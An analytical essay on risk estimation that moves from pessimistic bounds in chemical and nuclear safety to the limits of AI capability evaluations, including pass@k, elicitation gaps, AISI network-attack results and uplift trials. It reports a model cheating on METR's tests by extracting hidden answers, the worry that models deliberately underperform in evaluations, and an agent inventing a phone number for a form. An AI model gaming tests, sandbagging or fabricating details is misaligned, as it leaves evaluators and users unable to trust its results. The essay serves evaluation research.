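Values below the mean are harder to justify. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites, objected when analysts at the Y-12 plant used a median for the fraction of uranium metal that a fire would release. It called the method nonconservative and wanted the handbook's bounding value instead (DNFSB, 2008). Jamali's argument would not support the median either, because the median stays the same however uncertain the quantity becomes.

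### Prudence and priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that a dose estimate that is 1,000 times too high can lead to deaths as well as added expense, because regulators who overstate some risks more than others may deal with the wrong ones first. The same can happen when plant faults are ranked by their upper bounds.

They mainly criticized the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to estimate cancer risks mostly from animal tests. At each step it tended to choose the assumption that gave the higher risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts considered three choices with two options each: which animal to use, whether to scale doses to humans by weight or surface area, and which curve to use at low doses. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody knew which combination was right, but standard procedure produced an estimate at the top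 of the range.

Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but the regulator overestimates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then appear more dangerous, and banning it could do harm, especially if manufacturers replace it with A. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that using the most sensitive animal strain as a rule makes such errors more likely, because the exaggeration grows with the number of strains tested.

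A real example is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the amount of lead in petrol. Critics feared that this would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had calculated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had found near everyday levels, and it estimated deaths from heart disease only for white men aged 40 to 59. Comparing a pessimistic estimate for benzene with a restricted one for lead biased the comparison against the lead rule. But even the exaggerated benzene risk from service stations was fewer than four cancers a year, compared with up to 5,000 deaths a year that the lead rule might prevent, and the rule went ahead.

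Nichols and Zeckhauser also object that a pessimistic estimate hides a value judgement. A scientist who picks the higher of two plausible risk estimates has partly decided how cautious society should be, which is a job for accountable policy makers. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, a government can give each cancer death more weight without exaggerating the risk, as it can with deaths in large accidents.

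Nichols and Zeckhauser would have scientists report several estimates with a probability for each, and policy makers use the mean. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes 10, the mean is 1.9. This is about a fifth of the pessimistic estimate but nearly twice the most likely one. The probabilities are hard to find. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that for some steps, such as extrapolating from animals to humans, the only source is experts' subjective judgement, and they describe the full method as a long-term goal.

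### Estimates that only look conservative

Finkel, a risk researcher in Washington, agreed that one official estimate might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another a 1 in 10 chance, and that a regulator who compared them could misdirect resources. He added that a company has no incentive to pay for another animal test if the regulator will always use whichever test gives the highest risk. But he doubted that most estimates were as pessimistic as the critics claimed.

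Some standard assumptions underestimate risk. The EPA assumed that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, which was generally considered the most cautious plausible choice. For vinyl chloride, a straight line through the results at very high doses gave one-ninth the potency given by a line through the results at low doses. An enzyme turns vinyl chloride into the substance that causes the cancer, but it can convert only a limited amount, so extra vinyl chloride has little effect at high doses. At a smelter in Tacoma, better data cut the estimate of arsenic from the main stacks by a factor of four but roughly doubled the estimate for leaks. Leaks mattered more per kilogram because they occurred near the ground, so the two corrections tended to cancel out.

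Analysts also left out some sources of exposure, such as shower vapour. Someone with contaminated tap water may take in more of a chemical by breathing this vapour than by drinking the water. Risk assessments also treated everyone as equally susceptible to carcinogens, whereas Finkel tentatively estimated that one person in twenty is about 25 times more susceptible than the average. A pessimistic assumption elsewhere in the calculation might only compensate for such omissions. This is a reason to check the whole calculation before removing the pessimism from one part, but it is a poor reason to leave the calculation unchanged, because nobody can know whether the errors cancel without estimating the missing parts.

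DNFSB staff found this problem in the safety case for Building 235-F, a US Department of Energy facility. The analysis left out credible accidents and made some optimistic assumptions. Several conservative assumptions partly offset these, but the analysis included no calculation to show that they outweighed the omissions and the optimistic assumptions.

Finkel replies that every single-number summary contains a value judgement. Choosing the 95th percentile implies that an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate, because 5% × 19 equals 95% × 1. Choosing the median implies they are equally bad. The mean suits someone who thinks larger errors are worse, and it can exceed the 95th percentile. In one of his examples, each of three inputs could plausibly be 100 times higher or lower than its median, and the mean of their product is about four times the product's 95th percentile. A critic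 who replaced that bound with the mean would therefore raise the estimate.

This weakens the claim that means are value-free, but not Nichols and Zeckhauser's main argument. The expected number of deaths depends on the mean, and a policy maker who knows the mean can still decide to be more cautious.

A best estimate can also be less stable than a bound. Finkel discusses two otherwise identical rat studies that differ by a single tumour. The best-fitting curves put the low-dose risk at 1 in 1.7 million in one study and 1 in 10,000 in the other, a 170-fold difference, but the 95% upper limits differ by only about 25%.

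The critics' strongest evidence came from re-evaluations of the official risk estimates. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reported that every re-evaluation proposed up to that time had lowered the estimated risk, generally by a factor of about ten. Finkel suspected that this reflected which chemicals were chosen for re-evaluation. Regulators had little money to revisit old assessments, so they relied largely on studies by industry, which had more reason to re-examine a chemical if its estimated risk was likely to fall. The re-evaluations therefore show that some estimates were much too high, but they provide little evidence about the estimates that nobody re-examined.

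### Best estimate plus uncertainty

Analysts can avoid choosing a single number for each input, which is what much of the dispute is about. The Safety Directors Forum names "best estimate plus uncertainty", a method used for nuclear power plants, as an alternative to its own advice. The analyst builds a realistic model and gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. As in the 59-run reactor simulations, the computer then draws the inputs at random for each run, and the analyst compares one bound on the results with the limit.

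*Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2014) describes this comparison as a statistical test that uses a tolerance interval, often the 95/95 criterion in reactor analysis. All the deliberate pessimism is in that one bound, where a regulator can see it and argue about it.

Suppose the median dose from the waste-store fire is 0.2 mSv, and each of the three inputs has a 95th percentile ten times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 200 mSv, ten times the 20 mSv threshold. The true 95th percentile of the dose is 11 mSv, which is below the threshold.

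The analyst has to estimate that true percentile from a limited number of runs. The highest of 59 runs would be a valid 95/95 bound, but with uncertainties this wide it would typically be about 49 mSv, with only an 18% chance of being below 20 mSv. With 1,000 runs, which take almost no time for a simple dose formula, the analyst can use the 39th highest result as the bound, and this would typically be between 14 and 15 mSv.

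The method's accuracy depends on the distributions, and the assumption of independence is particularly easy to get wrong. If the logarithms of the three inputs had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, e.g. because a hotter fire both released more material and damaged the filters, the true 95th percentile would be 56 mSv instead of 11. An analyst who treated the inputs as independent would conclude that the dose was below the threshold, and more simulation runs would not correct the error. The 200 mSv estimate, though crude, would still have been above the true 95th percentile.

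Realistic models can also give false reassurance if the analyst leaves out the "plus uncertainty". In 1987 the EPA cut its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It based the change on a model of how mice and humans process the chemical. The EPA used best estimates for all 46 of the model's biological inputs, such as blood flow and organ weight, although some of the human values were impossible to measure. Finkel reports that two government scientists later ran the model 1,000 times, drawing each input from its plausible range. They found a more than 5% chance that the potency was higher than the EPA's original estimate, so using a 95% bound from the new model would have raised the official figure.

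## Why the highest AI capability score is not a ceiling

In a safety case, multiplying pessimistic inputs can produce an estimated dose far higher than anyone would receive. AI capability evaluations carry the opposite risk, because even the highest score, which is the most pessimistic result, may be too low. If a model completes a task once, testers know it can complete the task. Its best result is therefore a lower bound on its capability, even if that result is much more pessimistic than the average.

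A steel manufacturer can calculate a tolerance bound from ten toughness results because the rest of the steel comes from the same population. Testers can do something similar for repeated attempts by a model with the same prompt, tools and computing budget. They cannot calculate from those attempts how well the model would do with a better prompt or a new tool, just as a manufacturer cannot predict the toughness of cold steel from warm specimens. The difference between a model's measured performance and what better elicitation would show is called the elicitation gap, and a larger sample from the same set-up does not reduce it.

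### The chance of one success in k attempts

Evaluators use the term pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For a hacker who needs to get into a network only once, the 97% matters more than the 30%.

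Failures are much weaker evidence of what a model can do than successes are. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula with success and failure swapped. A model with a 26% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten attempts.

The usual way to estimate pass@k from test records comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is

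1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the record, are all failures. With three successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Here that estimate would be 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. By Jensen's inequality, random errors in the observed rate raise the average estimate of the chance that every attempt fails, and so lower the average estimate of pass@k. For a dangerous capability, an underestimate is less safe than an overestimate.

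The unbiased formula is right on average but can be far off in a single case. When k equals n, it can only give 0% or 100%, so three successes in ten attempts produce a pass@10 of 100%. Chen and colleagues avoided this by drawing 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Ten attempts are too few for a good estimate of pass@10 by any method. With three successes in ten, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is at least 9%, which would make pass@10 at least about 60%.

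Testers also have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging, because success rates vary widely between tasks. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. A hundred samples would have solved practically all of them if every problem had offered a 28.8% chance per sample. But three that Chen and colleagues print had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, and a hundred attempts have only a 39% chance of solving the hardest of these.

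Pass@k is a fair measure of the help a model gives only if someone can recognise a success. A refined version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 77.5% when the test programs were used to choose among them, but only 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one the model gave the highest average probability. A hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, so pass@k seems a fair measure of hacking. Someone who asks a hundred times for a laboratory procedure may not know which answer is correct, and pass@100 would then overstate the help they get.

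The settings that give a model its highest average score differ from those that give it the best chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Raising a model's "temperature" makes its answers more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. Testers who tune a model for its average score will therefore tend to underestimate what it could achieve in many attempts.

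### Ten attempts at a network attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

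| Question | Number to use | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model complete the attack at all? | Best attempt | Yes, all 32 steps |
| How often will one attempt succeed? | Success rate | 30% |
| How likely is an attacker with ten attempts to succeed at least once? | pass@10 | About 97%, if the true rate is 30% |
| How far does it get compared with earlier models? | Average steps | 22, against 16 for Opus 4.6 |
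| What could it do with better tools or a larger budget? | None of these | Unknown |

The average is the least useful of these numbers for a safety case. The three complete attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. The harm to the victim rises sharply when an attacker gains full control of the network, but the average doesn't show whether that happened, because a model could average 22 steps without taking over the network.

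Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts with the same budget and completed none. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so they are weak evidence that it could not complete the attack.

The 97% applies only to networks like the simulated one. AISI says that its networks have no active defenders and that the model faces no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the owner and make the second one harder, so the attempts would not be independent. AISI states its conclusion as a lower bound, that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

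In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would do at least this well about 18% of the time. But the April failure at Cooling Tower was not a ceiling, since the newer version completed it within weeks.

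### Scoring choices

Confidence intervals account for scatter in the results, but not for disagreement about what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research non-profit, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

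The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
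|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 | Not given |

Counting cheats as successes instead of failures multiplies the estimate by at least 24. The confidence interval for the standard method spans only a factor of eight, so an analyst who cautiously used its upper end of 40 hours would still have a figure below the other two estimates.

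The highest number is not necessarily the right one here. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file has shown some skill at breaking tests, but not that it can do a month and a half of programming. It might still have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating is arguably fairest, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains the very wide interval.

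METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and would not fully automate AI research. This conclusion may well be right, but the argument for it is a best estimate, and OpenAI supplied part of the evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that this review covered only confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

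A test can also run out of difficult tasks. When AISI calculates time horizons for hacking, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Within that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon. A perfect score shows that a model can do the hardest tasks in the test, and it may be able to do harder ones.

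The token limit suits AISI's purpose of comparing models over time. In February, AISI estimated from such results that the time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI says that the limit causes its results to understate what the models can do, so a safety case should not use these figures as upper bounds.

### How much elicitation changes the score

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when testers relax such limits. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those runs it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it was not. The token budgets were far above the usual defaults, and a model could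 submit up to 999 answers in a run. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from submitting more than once (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
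| TerminalBench (computer tasks using typed commands) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they should not be added together. On HealthBench, giving the models 600 times more tokens made almost no difference, but letting them submit several answers added 14 points. A tester who had tried only more tokens would have seen a flat curve and wrongly concluded that the models had reached their limit.

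Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback on whether answers were correct and 9.3 points without it. An attacker often gets this kind of feedback without extra effort.

These averages are less precise than they look. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains from larger budgets varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, each worth 8 points. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

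McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether performance was still rising at the largest token budget. They counted a curve as flat if it gained less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving. So were all ten models AISI had tested on a separate set of 71 hacking exercises. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, had found no plateau for seven models on the two simulated networks. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint levelled off on The Last Ones before reaching 100 million tokens, at an average that was high but short of full completion.

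Even a real plateau applies only to one way of using the tokens. The study deliberately used simple techniques, and McFadyen and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on what simple methods can bring out. A specialist with software designed for one task might get much better results.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an extreme example. GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then wrote better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on one attempt and 100% with several. Repeating the original test thousands of times would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but it would not have shown how much better the model could do with different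 scaffolding.

If testers keep the same token limit for years, their scores will probably understate capability more with each new model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving as the token budget grew.

### Outdated models in published evaluations

A safety case that relies on published research may understate capability because the researchers tested an old or cheap model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to compare each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time.

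The median paper was 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Still, about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21% disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on.

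The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18% of the full papers gave the date of the test, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so the gap for the whole literature could be anywhere between the two figures. Gringras and Salahshoor also stress that a large gap doesn't show a paper's findings are wrong, since a newer model might have failed the same tests. Until someone repeats those tests, though, a published failure is evidence about the model and settings the researchers used, and very weak evidence about a current model with good tools.

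### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

Scale creates a similar problem for rare behaviour. Testers may try a thousand queries before release, but users will then send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict from a small set of queries how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be.

They start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. If n queries have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

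1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries is pass@k with a different probability for each attempt. If each of a million queries had a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one would do so 63% of the time.

To forecast the largest probability, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest results in a sample. They convert each probability to a score:

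score = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the highest of these scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^-4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 10^-3.4, or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

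The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each, and Jones and colleagues calculated the chance that each of four Claude models would respond with a particular harmful sentence. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a lognormal curve to all the small-sample results.

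| | Line through the ten highest | Lognormal curve through all results |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

As with steel, a curve fitted to the bulk of the data was unreliable in the tail. Fitting only the extremes gave better forecasts, with errors more often on the safe side. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900.

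An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Ten points are very few for fitting a line, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts depend on which queries are in the small sample. They give no uncertainty ranges for the forecasts, so an analyst cannot turn a forecast into a 95% bound.

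The method did better in smaller and more realistic tests. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words from real instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another, they gave a model different sets of standing instructions and multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal method.

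All these forecasts assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones. Real attackers change their queries when one fails, and share whatever works. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against attackers who adapt in this way, and they made forecasts only for query sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample. Their method therefore helps to predict the effect of many more attempts of the same kind, but not the effect of better elicitation.

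### The dispute over upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, and that more thorough testing will not change this. Their main argument is that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. More training, new scaffolding or another way of interacting with the model might reveal a capability that earlier attempts missed. A model that can do parts of a dangerous task might also learn the rest from information it receives during use.

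Yet Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how much harm, by some measure, particular models could cause in a particular deployment. To get this bound, the developer replaces the people who might misuse the model with a red team of testers who are at least as capable. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists presumably cannot either.

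This is close to ONR's "bounding case". Here, the class to be covered is a set of attackers with certain skills, tools and time. The AI Security Institute similarly uses elicitation to model kinds of attacker that differ in technical ability, expert knowledge and access to computing. A score can be a bounding value for such a class even though it is only a lower bound on the most the model could do for any user.

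The two sides disagree less about misuse than their definitions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could assess misuse of an existing model if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think current evaluations are extremely likely to fall short of this standard. Government hackers may have more resources than any red team. If the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are published or stolen, attackers can do everything the evaluators could.

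Redwood Research recognises that a red team cannot substitute for the whole research community over several years. It proposes treating deployment as a series of short periods and repeating the tests whenever elicitation methods improve. The bound therefore holds only for a limited time, unlike the tolerance bound for a batch of steel. The approach works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded.

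The main disagreement is about harm that a model might do on its own initiative. For this kind of harm, it is not enough for evaluators to be better than human attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model acting autonomously might use abilities that no evaluator has brought out. A model might also deliberately underperform in tests, in which case its low scores would be very weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

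Redwood Research suggests training the model on some dangerous tasks and then measuring it on others, hoping that the training removes whatever was holding it back. It calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question and describes several ways this approach could fail. For example, a model trained to imitate people may do worse than one that uses its own methods. AI agents worked differently from human experts in one set of research tasks, checking their scores about eight times as often. Training also requires people who can demonstrate the task or judge the results, and nobody may be able to do either for a skill that exceeds human ability.

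Barnett and Thiergart seem to have the stronger case on this point. For misuse, a developer can compare the number and skill of its testers with those of likely attackers, but it has no similar comparison for what a model might do under conditions nobody has tried. Redwood's definition describes what an evaluation has to achieve to support a safety case, but a developer still has to show that its own evaluation achieves it.

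### One app in the App Store

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses "upper bound" in another sense, to mean the most an agent achieves when given ample resources and help with incidental obstacles. This is still a lower bound on what the model could do, but it should be higher than the one an automated benchmark gives, because a benchmark records a failure if the agent runs into a CAPTCHA or a website goes down.

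They argue that testers need large samples only to measure average performance. Spending the same money on one long, realistic task may be a better way to find out what is possible. In their first experiment, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

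People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. A benchmark might have recorded a failure at any of these points. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

The experiment proves that such an agent can get an app published with a little help, but it gives little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting pass@k for large k, or the success rate for a given budget, where testers can afford it. They also note that results can vary more between runs of one agent than between different agents, so a single run is a poor way to rank models.

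Cost affects how soon a rare success might become common. The agent spent only $25 developing and submitting the app, and about $975 checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through the wait, without prompting, it found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because an agent that can submit one app for $25 could soon submit thousands.

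## How to report the margin below a capability threshold

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to argue that the model is below a capability threshold, and by how much. High scores are the harmful ones for a dangerous capability, so a cautious margin is

margin = threshold − bounding estimate of capability

The bounding estimate should be higher than the average score, for any of four reasons:

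| Part of the allowance | Why the real danger could be greater than the average score suggests | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The tested attempts happened to go badly | More attempts or participants |
| Elicitation gap | The testers did not get the best out of the model | Better tools, larger budgets, more skilled testers |
| Progress before the next test | Users find better methods, or the developer upgrades the model | More frequent tests |
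| Mismatch between test and harm | The test is harder than real misuse, or leaves out ways the model could help | More realistic tests |

A statistician can calculate only the sampling error from the results. The other three need further experiments or a judgement that someone has to defend. A developer should state each part separately, because combining the worst plausible values of all four would compound the pessimism, as multiplying extreme inputs did for the fire in the waste store.

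### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, whereas most capability evaluations measure what the model does by itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the largest and longest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

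The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

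Afterwards, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals seem to share their upper end by coincidence.)

Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that doubled the success rate of novices. This limit of 2 is invented.

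| Number compared with the limit | Value | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the three core tasks | 0.79 | 1.21 | Passes |
| Pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.58 | Passes |
| Upper end of the pooled 95% interval | 2.62 | −0.62 | Fails |

The trial would also fail on a slightly less strict bound. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability above its upper end. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, a bound that leaves 5% above it would be about 2.4, and there is about a 13% chance that the true ratio is over 2. If the limit were 3, the trial would pass on both the bound and the average.

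The trial was too small for its main result to show that AI does not help at all. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but both were far lower. They calculate that with the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a success rate about 1.9 times as high. It therefore had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing an effect close to the invented limit.

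The figure of 2.62 accounts only for sampling error. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Someone with more practice might have got more help from the models. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check, so light use may not explain the small effect. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

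The models were also those of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only on 7 August, two weeks before the end. These results therefore cannot be used to calculate a bound for the models of late 2026.

The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, the materials and ready-made DNA fragments, and participants did not have to join the steps into one project. But participants had only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. With more time, it might have turned some of that partial progress into completed work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier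 risk".

### Two days of planning with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) was much smaller and involved no laboratory work. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic argues that such trials are more informative than quizzes because they involve real people and compare the model with the internet, which is already easily available.

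In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic set two limits. An uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25% on average. People with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

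Both averages are below 2.8, but Anthropic decided that the Opus 4 result was too close to that limit to rule out the need for its stricter level of safeguards, called ASL-3. A bound on the uplift would have led to the same decision, although the company did not give one.

The scores appear as 25% ± 13%, 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%. An outsider can't be sure how to calculate an upper bound on the uplift from them, because the figure after "±" could be the standard deviation between participants or a 95% interval for the group's average. The table gives the upper end of a 95% interval for the uplift under each reading, using Fieller's method for ratios and assuming nine people in each group.

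| Model | Average uplift | Upper end, if "±" is the standard deviation | Upper end, if "±" is a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.53 | About 4 | About 5 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 2.7 | About 3.5 |

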